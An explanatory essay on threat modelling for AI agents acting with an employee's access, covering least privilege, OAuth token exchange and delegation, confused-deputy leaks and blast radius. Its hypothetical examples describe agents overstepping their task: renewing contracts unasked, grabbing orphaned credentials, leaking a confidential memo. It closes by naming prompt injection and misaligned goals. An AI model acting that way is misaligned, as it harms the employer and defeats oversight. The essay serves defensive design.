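# Threat modelling for AI agents that act on an employee's behalf

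## Employees, service accounts and agents that act for an employee

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. Companies increasingly connect agents to their internal systems, and an agent often works with the access of the employee who gives it tasks, which can include a mailbox, shared files and accounting software. Threat modelling for such an agent means working out in advance what harm it could do with that access and what would stop it. The SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, surveyed over 500 security professionals in 2026 and found that 74% of organisations already use AI agents or automations that need credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*. That figure includes ordinary automation, so the share of companies whose agents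 use an employee's access is probably lower.

A threat model describes what an organisation wants to protect, what could go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether that response is good enough. It follows four questions that fifteen practitioners set out in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*. One of the fifteen, Shostack (2024), explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that the wording "What can go wrong?" is deliberately loose, so that people without security jargon can answer and to avoid arguments about what counts as a threat. The loose wording is useful here because much of what can go wrong with an employee's agent involves no attacker.

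### Identity, access and least privilege

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines many of the terms used in access control. Its *Glossary* defines an identity as the set of attributes that distinguishes one subject in a given context, such as one staff account at one company. In authentication, a subject shows that it controls the account's password, security key or other authenticator. The subject need not be human, since another NIST definition covers "a user, process, or device". Authorisation is the decision to grant access, which software usually makes by evaluating the subject's attributes, such as role or department. A credential is the data that ties an identity to its authenticator.

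A successful login is evidence only that a person or program controls an authenticator. It does not indicate what that person or program is trying to do, or who asked for it.

Least privilege is the standard answer to how much an organisation should authorise. NIST's catalogue of security controls, in the copy at STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, limits access to what "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" need for the tasks the organisation has assigned to them. An agent working for an employee is clearly such a process. Limiting access by task is harder. Most companies set an employee's permissions by role, because a clerk's tasks change from day to day and nobody wants to file an access request before each one.

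Permissions are easier to fit to software that does one job. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* defines a service account, roughly, as an account used by an application or other computing workload rather than a person. It has no password and can't be used to sign in through a browser. Because it belongs to no particular employee, Google Cloud advises administrators to manage it as part of the application it serves, and to create and retire the two together. Google also recommends a separate account for each application, because applications that share one come to need different permissions over time, and the shared account accumulates them all.

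### Agents and their harnesses

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, describes an agentic system as a language model surrounded by external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. Unlike a plain chatbot, such a system can pursue an underspecified objective and take actions along the way. One example in the paper is "Minimise downtime for this server", which sets a goal without specifying a method.

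The software around the model is the harness. In OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, the harness is the layer that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and a place to run. It works in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the employee's request, some background and a list of available tools.
2. The model returns text that names a tool and the inputs for it, for instance a mail search and its search terms.
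3. The harness makes the call, using whatever credentials it has, and adds the result to the model's context.
4. The model produces its next step in light of that result, and the loop continues until the model's output marks the work as finished or something outside it intervenes.

The model by itself only produces text. The tools and credentials that people connect to the harness determine what an agent can access. OpenAI warns that a harness does not inherently isolate anything, so any isolation has to come from the environment it runs in and the controls around it.

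An agent that acts for a named employee, with access derived from that employee's, is a *delegated agent*.

### One invoice, handled three ways

OpenAI compares the three actors using a hypothetical invoice workflow. An employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and the vendor record, notices anything odd, and decides whether to proceed or escalate. Conventional software applies fixed validation and payment rules, and stops when input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, and chooses which of its tools to use.

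Now the agent finds that a document-signing subscription needed for invoice processing is about to lapse, and tries to renew it. The vendor may be approved, the amount may be within the limit, and every component involved may permit the payment. But signing a contract has legal consequences, and the agent's job was to process invoices. In OpenAI's version, the employee recognises a new commitment and escalates, while the conventional software stops.

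This description makes the employee and the software look a little more careful than they are. Many clerks would renew a cheap subscription without asking anyone, and a rule that checked only the vendor and the amount would pay a renewal invoice like any other. But unless a developer had written it in, the conventional program could not detect that the subscription was about to lapse, connect the lapse with its own work and start a payment that no invoice had called for. The agent can do this because of the same adaptability that makes it useful.

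| | Employee | Software on a service account | Delegated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step | The employee | A developer, in advance | The model, during the work |
| Width of access | A whole role | One job, if well designed | Up to everything the employee can reach |
| Speed | Human | Machine | Machine |
| When it stops | In doubt, on request, or at the end of the day | At input its rules do not cover | When the model's output ends the task, or an outside control blocks it |
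| Who owns it | A line manager answers for the role | The application's team, if anyone has recorded one | The employee directs it; another team may have deployed it |

Most of the difficulty comes from how an agent chooses its next step. In conventional distributed systems, the code fixes which operations can call which others. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent's sequence of operations is determined only while it runs. That sequence depends on text that mixes instructions with whatever the agent has just read. This undermines least privilege in its usual form, since an administrator cannot list the permissions a job needs before anyone knows the steps. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege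 for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Nine months later, Zhou and Zhang still counted this among the basic challenges. The initial grant of access has to let the agent find out what the task involves while limiting what it can do with what it learns.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues for letting an assistant inherit its user's document rights, so that the company need not write its access policy a second time. This saves work, but it gives the agent the employee's access without the restraints that helped make wide access acceptable, such as training, the fear of losing a job and the limited number of files a person can open in a day.

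The narrow service account in the table is a design goal that many real accounts don't meet. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) analysed 789 open-source applications built for AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small functions on demand. They compared the permissions developers had granted with those required by all the cloud service calls in the source code. They found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications. The average application held 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55.

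A few wildcards raise that average enormously, so it is a poor guide to the typical application. A developer who writes a wildcard in place of a list can grant every action on a service, or on all of Amazon's services, with one character. A task-management application in the same study is perhaps more representative of everyday carelessness. Each of its five functions needed one database permission and had six, so the function for listing tasks could also delete them. The sample consists of public projects on GitHub, and companies' private systems may be better or worse.

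Google warns in its guidance that service accounts often have greater access than other identities and tend to gain more as applications grow. Depending on an organisation's settings, some Google services create a default service account that can read and modify everything in a project.

Silverfort, an identity-security vendor, found that 40% of non-human identities in the cloud (such as service accounts, tokens and keys) have no owner, according to BetaNews' *Why non-human identities are a security priority*. The article adds that only 5.7% of organisations say they can accurately list all of their non-human identities. In the customer data behind Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), about 29% of Google Cloud service accounts with active keys had keys more than three years old, up from about 17% in 2023. Silverfort and Datadog both sell products for this problem, so their exact figures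 should be treated with some care. A Sophos survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders, summarised by ASIS International, listed weak management of non-human identities (40.6%) just behind human error (42.7%) among the root causes of identity-based attacks.

So a badly kept service account can easily have wider access than an employee's agent, but its permissions are easier to correct. Yeboah-Duako and Datta could calculate the 1.55 figure because they could read the code, and an administrator can do much the same to trim an over-privileged service account. A delegated agent has no equivalent code to read, and the right set of permissions changes with each request.

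### Alice, her agent and the import account

The running example is Alice, a fictional accounts-payable clerk. She can read and send email, read 40,000 shared files, edit the purchase ledger and release payments of up to $10,000 each. Her agent uses her access, so it can do all of this too.

Another invented example, for comparison, is a nightly import that runs under its own service account. It reads one mail folder, where suppliers' invoices arrive, and adds rows to one table. In this example, someone has kept the import that narrow and a named team looks after it.

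If the import goes wrong, it can fill the table with bad rows, but it can't send messages or pay anyone. Alice's agent can do both, and quickly. Her $10,000 limit was sensible for a person who checks each payment before releasing it, but it caps only individual payments. Software can submit forty payments at the limit, totalling $400,000, in the time Alice takes to check one.

The cyber agencies advise against arrangements like Alice's. They recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. A company that followed this advice strictly would not let an agent use her payment rights. It would also lose much of the benefit it hoped to get from the agent, which explains the pressure to connect it anyway.

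Suppose Alice asks the agent to compare this week's invoices from one supplier with the purchase ledger and list any that disagree. The agent needs to read a handful of messages, that supplier's ledger entries and perhaps a few purchase orders in the shared files. It doesn't need to edit anything, send mail or make payments, but it can still edit the ledger and make payments while it does the task.

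A *permission* is what a system technically lets an identity do. *Task authority* is what the employee and the organisation have authorised for the task at hand, which is usually much less. As OpenAI puts it, "A runtime credential is not task authority." Zhou and Zhang likewise describe a task grant as a part of the user's own authority, passed to the agent under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. If Alice's company does not let clerks take on new suppliers alone, her instruction to add one does not authorise the agent to do so, even if the ledger would accept the entry.

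The import account's permissions nearly match its task authority, because the account has one task and someone limited its permissions to fit. Alice's permissions extend well beyond her task authority, and she stays within that authority by knowing what she is supposed to be doing. Her agent can also do much more than its task authorises, but it has only the model's interpretation of her request to guide it. When the agent submits a $4,000 payment, the payment system checks the account, the action and the amount, but it doesn't check the payment against Alice's request, which is in a chat window the system doesn't read.

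## How an agent comes to hold an employee's access

The $4,000 payment goes through because the request arrives with valid access to the payment system. The way the agent was connected determines whose access it uses and how much of that access it has. The agent may run inside Alice's own session, hold a token that carries part of her access, sign in to its own account, or work through a single service account for all its users.

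### Inside Alice's session

An employee can give an agent her access without an administrator's help, which is much of the appeal. Suppose Alice installs an agent on her laptop. The operating system runs it under her user account, like any other program she starts. If she has signed in to the purchase ledger in her browser, an agent that controls the browser can use the open session. She might also paste her password or an access key into the agent's settings so that it can sign in without her.

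The ledger then receives requests from Alice's session and applies Alice's permissions. Those requests don't show that a program chose the action. Her security key doesn't help, because she used it before the agent started.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by two of the agency's identity specialists, treats these habits as old mistakes that companies are repeating with agents. It objects to shared credentials mainly on grounds of accountability. Once Alice and the agent use the same password, a login doesn't show which of them acted. This matters most in areas such as finance, where a company needs non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a person can't later deny a transaction. An agent running in a local user account creates the same problem and also gets broad access. Such agents are hard to list in a central register, and people who run them tend to keep credentials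 in local files.

The post also objects to long-lived keys. An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with each request. It works for anyone who has a copy and typically gives access to the whole service. NIST notes that people often leave keys in configuration files and logs, and that an agent adds to the risk by carrying them across networks and tools. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for applying existing identity standards to agents, calls static API keys an antipattern for much the same reasons.

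Alice can end the agent's access to her session by closing the program and signing out, but a key she pasted into a settings file months ago still works until someone revokes it. An administrator who ends the session locks Alice out along with the agent.

The agent can also gain more access than Alice has. NIST warns that an agent may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain further privileges. One of Alice's 40,000 shared files could easily be a script containing a former colleague's password. The post recommends running local agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. A sandbox limits what the agent can access on the laptop, but if Alice's ledger session is available inside it, the agent can still do everything in the ledger that Alice is allowed to do.

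### With a delegated token

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving a program some of a person's access without the person's password. It relies on an *authorisation server*, often part of the company's sign-on system, which issues *access tokens*. The program presents a token with each request, and the system it calls uses the token to decide what to allow. Kasselman and colleagues recommend this sequence when a user delegates to an agent:

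1. The agent sends Alice's browser to the authorisation server with a list of the access it wants.
2. Alice signs in there, preferably with a phishing-resistant method such as a passkey, and approves the request.
3. The server returns a code to the agent.
4. The agent authenticates with its own credential and redeems the code for an access token.

The agent never handles Alice's password. The language model should not have access to the token either, because malicious text could cause the model to disclose it. The harness can instead hold the token and attach it to calls.

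Alice's agent uses several systems, and a token meant for one of them should not work on the others. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) defines a way to trade one token for another. The harness sends the authorisation server a *subject token*, which represents Alice, and can name the target system and the access it is requesting there. It may add an *actor token*, which represents the agent. The server validates the request, applies the company's policy and issues a new token.

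If the harness sends only the subject token, the result can only be *impersonation*. The agent then has Alice's rights within some defined context, and the ledger can't distinguish it from her. Under *delegation*, the agent keeps its own identity and the token records that it acts for Alice. Decoded, a delegation token for her agent might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
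  "aud": "https://ledger.company.example",
  "sub": "alice@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "scope": "ledger.read",
  "exp": 1796465100
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is Alice and the actor (`act`) is the agent. The token works only at the ledger (`aud`), only for reading (`scope`), and only until 10:05 UTC on 5 December 2026 (`exp`). Without the `act` line, this would be an impersonation token. Alice's subject token can also contain a `may_act` field naming the agent, which the server can use to refuse an exchange by any other program.

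The `act` field identifies who is acting, but the scope and the target system determine how much they can do. Impersonation can therefore be narrower than delegation. Jones and colleagues allow for an impersonation token that works only once, while a careless administrator could issue a delegation token with every right Alice has.

The field is also useless if the ledger checks only `sub`, because the ledger will then treat the agent as Alice, whatever else the token contains. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's identity in a different field, `client_id`, which identifies the program that obtained the token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) observes that existing specifications offer no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across different kinds of token.

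### Ending delegated access

Suppose Alice's company suspends her agent at 10:00. The authorisation server can refuse to issue more tokens, but the ledger may keep accepting the one above until 10:05. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the first doesn't necessarily revoke the second. A server can also issue a refresh token that lets the agent keep obtaining access after Alice's original credential has stopped working.

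The faster an agent works, the more unauthorised operations it can carry out after its access is revoked. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) summarises an analysis by Parakhin in which the number of these operations scales with *v* × *TTL*, where *v* is the agent's rate of operations and *TTL* is the token's lifetime. An agent that makes one call a second could make 3,600 more calls on a token with an hour left, or 60 on a token with a minute left. Parakhin proposes tying a token's validity to a count of operations, so that the maximum number of unauthorised operations is the same at any speed.

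The ledger can also check with the authorisation server whether a token is still active, a procedure called introspection in OAuth. If it does this for every request, most of the gap disappears, but each request then requires an extra call.

Stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations, as OpenAI points out, and this is easy to forget during an incident. Ending the task might leave a valid token with another service, and revoking a credential doesn't halt work already under way.

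### With an account of its own

An administrator can instead give the agent its own identity and grant permissions to it directly. The agent authenticates with its own credential and obtains a token on its own behalf. Kasselman and colleagues want each agent to have exactly one identifier, bound to a cryptographic credential that expires quickly. An example is `spiffe://company.example/invoice-agent`, which uses SPIFFE, an existing framework for identifying running software. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal by an Anthropic engineer, adapts the approach to platforms that host many agents for each customer. It gives every agent an identifier that the platform can't reassign to another.

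The ledger handles the agent like a service account, applying the agent's permissions rather than Alice's. An administrator can disable the agent without locking Alice out, but when Alice changes jobs or leaves, the agent keeps its access unless someone remembers to remove it.

The main weakness is that the administrator has to guess what Alice will ask for. Tallam notes that an agent confined to its own service identity may be unable to complete the work. Each time the agent is refused access, the administrator has a reason to add another permission, so the account accumulates permissions as other service accounts do.

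### Through a shared service account

Suppose a company sets up a finance assistant for 200 employees. The assistant reads the file store through one service account, which can open 200,000 files, including payroll. One of the employees, Alice, asks why staff costs rose last month. The assistant opens the payroll files, which she can't open herself, and gives her an accurate summary that includes two colleagues' salaries.

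The file store worked as its administrators configured it. The request came from the assistant's account, which is allowed to read payroll, and the file store has no information about who asked the assistant. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with wide authority misuses it on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. An attacker can exploit the problem deliberately, but it can also arise from an ordinary question like Alice's.

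The assistant's developers can try to prevent this by checking each user's rights before the assistant retrieves anything. The protection then depends on a layer of software above the file store, which can fail. Tallam describes a fault in a working enterprise AI platform, where a gateway was supposed to confine each session to one collaboration workspace. When the gateway failed to bind a session to its workspace, it silently fell back to a global context. Users stayed signed in, and their later requests reached resources outside their intended limits. The engineers fixed the fault by making the request fail whenever the binding failed. This is only one case, but the mistake is easy to make because falling back keeps the product working.

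Revoking access is also awkward. Removing Alice from the assistant's user list stops her from making requests, if the assistant enforces the list. An administrator with only a vague suspicion will probably hesitate to disable the service account, because that would cut off all 200 people.

The nightly import also uses one account with fixed permissions. It doesn't have the payroll problem because nobody asks it questions, so there is no user with narrower rights than its own.

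### The permissions as sets

A permission can be written as a pair of an action and a resource, such as (read, payroll file 12). Let *A* be the set of Alice's permissions, *G* the set that the company grants to the agent itself, *T* the set that the task calls for, and *S* the set held by the shared service account. The effective permissions *E* are then:

- in Alice's session, *E* = *A*
- with a well-built delegated token, *E* = *A* ∩ *G* ∩ *T*
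- with the agent's own account, *E* = *G*
- with the shared account, *E* = *S*, whoever asks

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so the delegated agent may do only what appears in all three sets. Tallam states the same condition in words, saying that the authorisation of the person who starts the work is necessary but not sufficient for access further along.

Suppose Alice asks the agent to compare one supplier's invoices with the ledger, and *G* lets the agent read supplier mail, the ledger and a folder of 3,000 purchase orders. Alice can open only 2,500 of the orders because the rest belong to a division she doesn't handle. This supplier accounts for 40 of the orders.

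| Arrangement | Effective permissions | Shared files the agent can open | Can it release payments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's session | *A* | 40,000 | Yes, up to $10,000 each |
| Delegated token without a task limit | *A* ∩ *G* | 2,500 | No |
| Delegated token with a task limit | *A* ∩ *G* ∩ *T* | 40 | No |
| The agent's own account | *G* | 3,000 | No |
| Shared service account | *S* | 200,000 | Only if *S* includes it |

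The shared account lets Alice obtain files she couldn't open herself, namely *S* minus *A*. If the account can open everything she can, that is 160,000 files. The agent's own account has a smaller version of the same leak, since the agent can use it to show her the 500 purchase orders from the other division.

RFC 8693 defines the request and the response, but leaves the meaning of the resulting token to whoever runs the authorisation server. It doesn't calculate the intersection, so a server that copies Alice's full rights into a token with a correct `act` field complies with the standard.

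The notation also leaves out quantity. A set that permits one payment permits any number of them, so the payment system has to enforce any cap on the daily total.

### Putting the task into the token

*A* and *G* already exist in the company's directories, but *T* changes with each request. OpenAI proposes handling *T* with a *task token*. When Alice assigns the work, the company's software creates a token bound to her and to the running copy of the agent. The token can also record the permitted purpose and scope. The harness then exchanges it for narrower, short-lived credentials, each intended for a specific resource and action.

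For the invoice comparison, the harness could obtain one credential to read this supplier's messages and another to read its ledger entries. An attempt to obtain a payment credential would fail at the exchange, before the agent had contacted the payment system. If the task needed more access, someone would have to approve a new grant. The company can refuse access at many more points this way than with a single login at the start of the day.

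Somebody still has to turn Alice's request into a list of resources and actions. Kasselman and colleagues call the request a mission and expect a planning step to translate it into access requirements. They say that translation is outside their document's scope, so the standards can carry *T* once it exists but don't produce it.

Tallam reports on PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues that derives the expected tool calls from a description of the task in ordinary language. In its tests, PAuth completed all the benign tasks and raised a warning on all the attacks. But real requests are often vaguer than test tasks. If Alice writes "sort out last week's invoices", two competent clerks could disagree about whether that includes correcting the ledger. And if the agent's own model draws up the list of expected calls, a misreading of the request will also set the wrong limits. Finalizing the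 list before the agent reads any email would at least help, because nothing in the email could then add to it.

Even a correct list can lose precision when it is encoded in a token. A traditional OAuth scope is a short label such as `ledger.read`, which would typically cover every supplier. Jones and colleagues also specify that a token requested for several systems carries every requested scope at every one of them. If the agent needs to read mail and write to the ledger, a harness that requests "read" and "write" for both systems in one request is asking for four rights instead of two. The extra rights include writing to Alice's mailbox. Using a separate token for each system avoids this.

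*Rich authorization requests*, a published extension to OAuth, let a program make a structured request for narrower access than the coarse labels allow, such as "read entries for this supplier dated this week". NIST lists the extension among its remedies for overly broad access. However, the ledger must be able to enforce such a limit, and older business software often can't.

A related proposal, *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), protects a request after it has entered a company's systems. A single payment may pass through several internal programs, any of which could misuse a general access token. Under the proposal, the first program would exchange the access token for one bound to a single transaction. The new token lasts minutes at most, works only inside one trust domain (a group of systems under common security policies), and can hold details that no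 later program may alter. If it specifies $4,000 to a certain supplier, a compromised program further along can't use it to send $9,000. But the token won't stop the $4,000 payment if the agent should never have requested it.

NIST also recommends using a protocol called DPoP to bind tokens to a cryptographic key, so that a thief who copies a token can't use it without the key. This too protects against outsiders, but Alice's agent can legitimately use the key, so DPoP doesn't limit what the agent does with its token.

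### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the invoice agent finds an underpaid invoice and passes the correction to a payments agent run by the treasury team. The payments agent should exchange the invoice agent's token for a new one. Kasselman and colleagues advise against forwarding tokens when a tool calls further services, because forwarding makes tokens easier to steal and helps an attacker move between systems.

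RFC 8693 can record the handover by nesting one actor inside another:

```json
"sub": "alice@company.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "payments-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The outer actor is the current one, and the inner actor came before it. Jones and colleagues allow the inner entry only as history, so a system that receives the token must not use it in an access decision. The payment system therefore checks only Alice and the payments agent. Both may release payments, so it allows this one, even though the invoice agent that caused it has no payment rights.

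To prevent this, access has to shrink or stay the same at each handover. If two agents' own permissions are *G*₁ and *G*₂, the second should be able to do only what is in *A* ∩ *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ ∩ *T*. *G*₁ contains no payments, so neither does the result. The authorisation server has to enforce this by issuing a second token that grants nothing the first one lacked. However, this makes the handover pointless, because the invoice agent called the payments agent to make a payment it couldn't make itself. The correction then needs a new grant from Alice or someone else with the right to give one.

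In longer chains, the combined result can be wrong even when every approval and refusal of access is right. In Tallam's example, an analyst asks for a summary of a company's liabilities. One agent splits up the request, another retrieves documents and a third writes the summary. The retrieval agent can open the deal room but not a restricted workspace that contains a memo on a possible large liability. The analyst can then receive a summary that looks complete but omits the most important item. An agent can also make the opposite error and reveal a secret by combining two documents that someone is allowed to read separately. Tallam considers that problem unsolved in general.

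The record of a delegation chain is unreliable across products. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but has no interoperable rules for preserving or validating the path over successive exchanges. It proposes six formats for recording the path. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different field, with a verifiable entry for each handover, and aims to prevent privileges from growing with each one. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) would record the acting agent in transaction tokens.

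If the payments agent belonged to Alice's bank, it would rely on the bank's authorisation server instead of the company's. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) covers that case. The company's server issues a signed grant addressed to the bank's server, which validates it and issues its own access token. The bank can then tell who made the original request without accepting the company's internal tokens.

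### Where the standards stand

Most of these proposals come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Individuals can submit drafts to it, and a draft lapses after six months unless it is renewed or replaced. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts aimed at the OAuth working group alone. A product that "supports the IETF draft" may therefore implement a proposal that nobody else will adopt.

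| Document | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Published as a proposed standard |
| Rich authorization requests (RFC 9396) | Published |
| Identity chaining, by Schwenkschuster and colleagues | Approved; in the editor's queue in August 2026 |
| Transaction tokens, by Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Working-group consensus; submission for approval planned for December 2026 |
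| Agent authentication and authorisation, by Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by a working group and replaced by a new draft by September 2026 |
| Actor chains, by Prasad and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues | Individual drafts from June and March 2026 |
| Agents in transaction tokens, by Raut | Individual draft; the May revision was due to expire on 23 November 2026 |

A company may not be able to buy the feature even though its specification has been published. DeCock's employer, Duende, makes authorisation-server software and was still considering support for rich authorization requests in August 2026. The same article describes an early draft that would build on them. Under the draft, a payment system could reject an agent's request and demand a token for that exact payment. The authorisation server would issue the token only after the right person had approved the payment.

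A company can already give agents short-lived tokens, each restricted to one system and marked with the agent's identity. But products from different vendors may not yet represent a chain of agents in the same way. Companies that need such chains now will have to keep them inside one vendor's platform or write their own rules for narrowing access along the chain.

### Delegated access or a separate account

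NIST and OpenAI both want the agent to have its own identity, bound to the user it works for. This amounts to delegation with a limit on what the agent may do. Both argue from how the mechanisms work and give no incident counts. OpenAI also sells agents to the companies it is advising. The reasoning seems sound for open-ended work, but I think it's weaker for routine jobs.

With delegation, each user's limits apply automatically. If Alice's colleague Ben can open only 500 files, the same agent can open at most those 500 when acting for him, and nobody has to maintain a second set of rules. Each request is also tied to a named user, although the name alone doesn't establish that the user asked for that particular action.

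The nightly import would gain little from this, because its steps are the same every night and its own account already fits them. If it ran on Alice's delegated access, it would stop when she left the company. Until then, the authorisation server would have to correctly limit her access to 40,000 files and her payment rights every night. An error there could expose anything in *A*, including the parts that the import's own narrow account could never reach.

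Alice's own requests vary too much for an account like that. On Monday she wants invoices compared, on Tuesday she wants to know why a delivery is late, and on Wednesday she needs a reply to an angry supplier. An account that could do all of this would need to read most of what she reads, so it would lose the limited access that made it attractive. If her colleagues used it too, it would become a shared account and have the payroll problem.

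The choice between them depends on whether someone can write down the steps in advance. For Alice, that suggests a delegated token that can read but not pay, limited to the task where the systems allow it. If the company also wants to automate payments, it can give a separate account the right to pay invoices that a person has already approved. That job is fixed enough for ordinary software to do without a language model.

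## When the agent does more than the employee asked

Limiting an agent's token to one task takes work, and some companies let the agent use a person's identity instead. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 31% of organisations allowed AI agents to operate under human user identities. These agents hold permissions that administrators chose for people, and people don't use most of their permissions.

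### The access people don't use

Security vendors Oso and Cyera studied 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion application permissions for Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026). Over 90 days, the workers used only 4% of their permissions and accessed only 9% of the sensitive data they could reach.

The 4% figure is low in large part because many people have an account but never open the application. According to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), only four workers in 100 took any action in most applications. Active workers used 17% of their permissions, which is probably a better guide to Alice, who uses her applications every day.

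Neither percentage shows how many files Alice would open. Oso counts a permission as used after a single use, so reading one shared file is enough for her permission to read files to count as used. The 9% is based on individual records. If it applied to her 40,000 files, she would open about 3,600 in three months, or more than 50 every working day, which seems high for a clerk.

Oso and Cyera both sell products for this problem. Oso acknowledges that the companies in the sample already invest in managing access, so the gap may be wider elsewhere. The study didn't measure agents, and Oso labels its comparison with an agent that reaches 100% of the data in seconds as an illustration. An agent that is comparing invoices has no particular reason to open the board minutes. The data does support the claim that companies grant far more access than their employees use, mostly without consequences.

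An agent may open files that the employee could open but wouldn't, largely because searching takes it so little effort. To find a file on a shared drive, Alice has to guess where a colleague put it, and after a few minutes she gives up. Her agent can call a search tool that covers all 40,000 files, then open fifty results with little more effort than opening one. Alice also works in two or three folders out of habit and has forgotten that the others exist. The agent's search includes those folders, so searching for a supplier's name can return a purchase order next to a lawyer's letter about a dispute.

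If Alice does come across the lawyer's letter, she may wonder whether she was meant to see it, then close it or ask her manager. She also knows she could lose her job for misusing it. Many models also respond cautiously to such a letter, but the company can't discipline a model that gets this wrong.

These restraints, such as Alice's limited time and her wish to keep her job, act as an unwritten control. Nobody records them in a risk register, so nobody has to sign off on losing them when an agent takes her place. The control was never perfect, since some employees do look up their colleagues' salaries, but the company relied on it when it gave a clerk access to 40,000 files. The nightly import had no similar restraints, so someone had to write its account's limits down as permissions.

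### Measuring what the agent could do

OpenAI suggests three measures for comparing deployments. The *reachable surface* is everything open to the agent, including data, systems, actions and destinations. The *blast radius* is the harm still possible with enforced controls in place. The *maximum completed effect* is the worst outcome the agent can bring about before someone or something independent of it has to make another decision.

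For an agent running in Alice's session, the measures look like this:

| | Alice's agent | The import account |
|---|---|---|
| Data it can read | Her mailbox, 40,000 shared files, the ledger | One mail folder |
| Actions | Send mail, edit the ledger, release payments | Add rows to one table |
| Destinations | Any email address, any payee the payment system accepts | The same table |
| Blast radius | Leaked files, a corrupted ledger, many wrong payments of up to $10,000 each | False or missing invoices in the table |
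| Maximum completed effect | Paying out the whole bank balance, or sending the files to an outsider | A table full of bad rows, until a clerk decides whether to pay from it |

The last row depends on when a person next has to make a decision. Suppose the company caps the agent's payments at $50,000 a day, and the cap resets at midnight. Over a three-day weekend, the agent could pay out $150,000 before anyone had to review the payments. If the payment system instead locked at $50,000 until a manager reopened it, the agent could pay out no more than that on its own.

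A leaked price list may be worse than the payments. A bank can sometimes recover money sent to the wrong supplier, but Alice can't take back a price list that a competitor has seen. OpenAI notes that reading sensitive data may not change any system, yet a later disclosure can be impossible to undo. A review that checks only for permissions to edit, delete or pay would therefore miss part of the danger in her file access.

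### Two permissions that are harmless apart

Suppose a supplier writes to ask why its invoice is still unpaid, and Alice asks the agent to find out and reply. The agent searches her mail and the shared files and finds a memo in which the finance director explains that the company will drop this supplier in January and is holding back disputed sums until then. The agent puts this into a clear, polite email and sends it to the supplier.

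Alice was allowed to read the memo and to email suppliers, and in this case she had told the agent to email them. An administrator who reviewed those permissions one at a time could reasonably approve both. Together they allow confidential information to leave the company, and OpenAI recommends testing such combinations as well as each capability alone. Thirty permissions make 435 possible pairs, but most are of little interest. A reviewer can start with those that connect a sensitive source to an outside destination.

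Restricting one channel may not stop an agent from disclosing data through another. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before the agent sends it. The approval limits what the agent can send as a reply, but the agent has already read the records and may have another permitted way to disclose them. Alice's agent might be able to share a file link, invite the supplier to a meeting or comment in the supplier's portal.

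The permission sets described earlier don't capture this problem well, because Alice's job could legitimately include both reading the memo and writing to the supplier. The company needs a rule about sequence, for instance that an agent can't send anything outside the company once it has read a confidential file. Even that rule fails if the agent saves notes between tasks, because it could write down the file's contents during one task and send them during the next.

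The import account also reads mail that might contain confidential information. But it can only write to the invoice table, so it can't pass that information to the supplier.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check on the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

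- *Overeagerness*: the agent works towards the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find.
- *Honest mistakes*: the agent misjudges what an action will affect, such as by treating a shared resource as a test copy.
- *Prompt injection*: someone plants instructions in a file, web page or tool result to redirect the agent.
- *A misaligned model*: the agent pursues a goal of its own.

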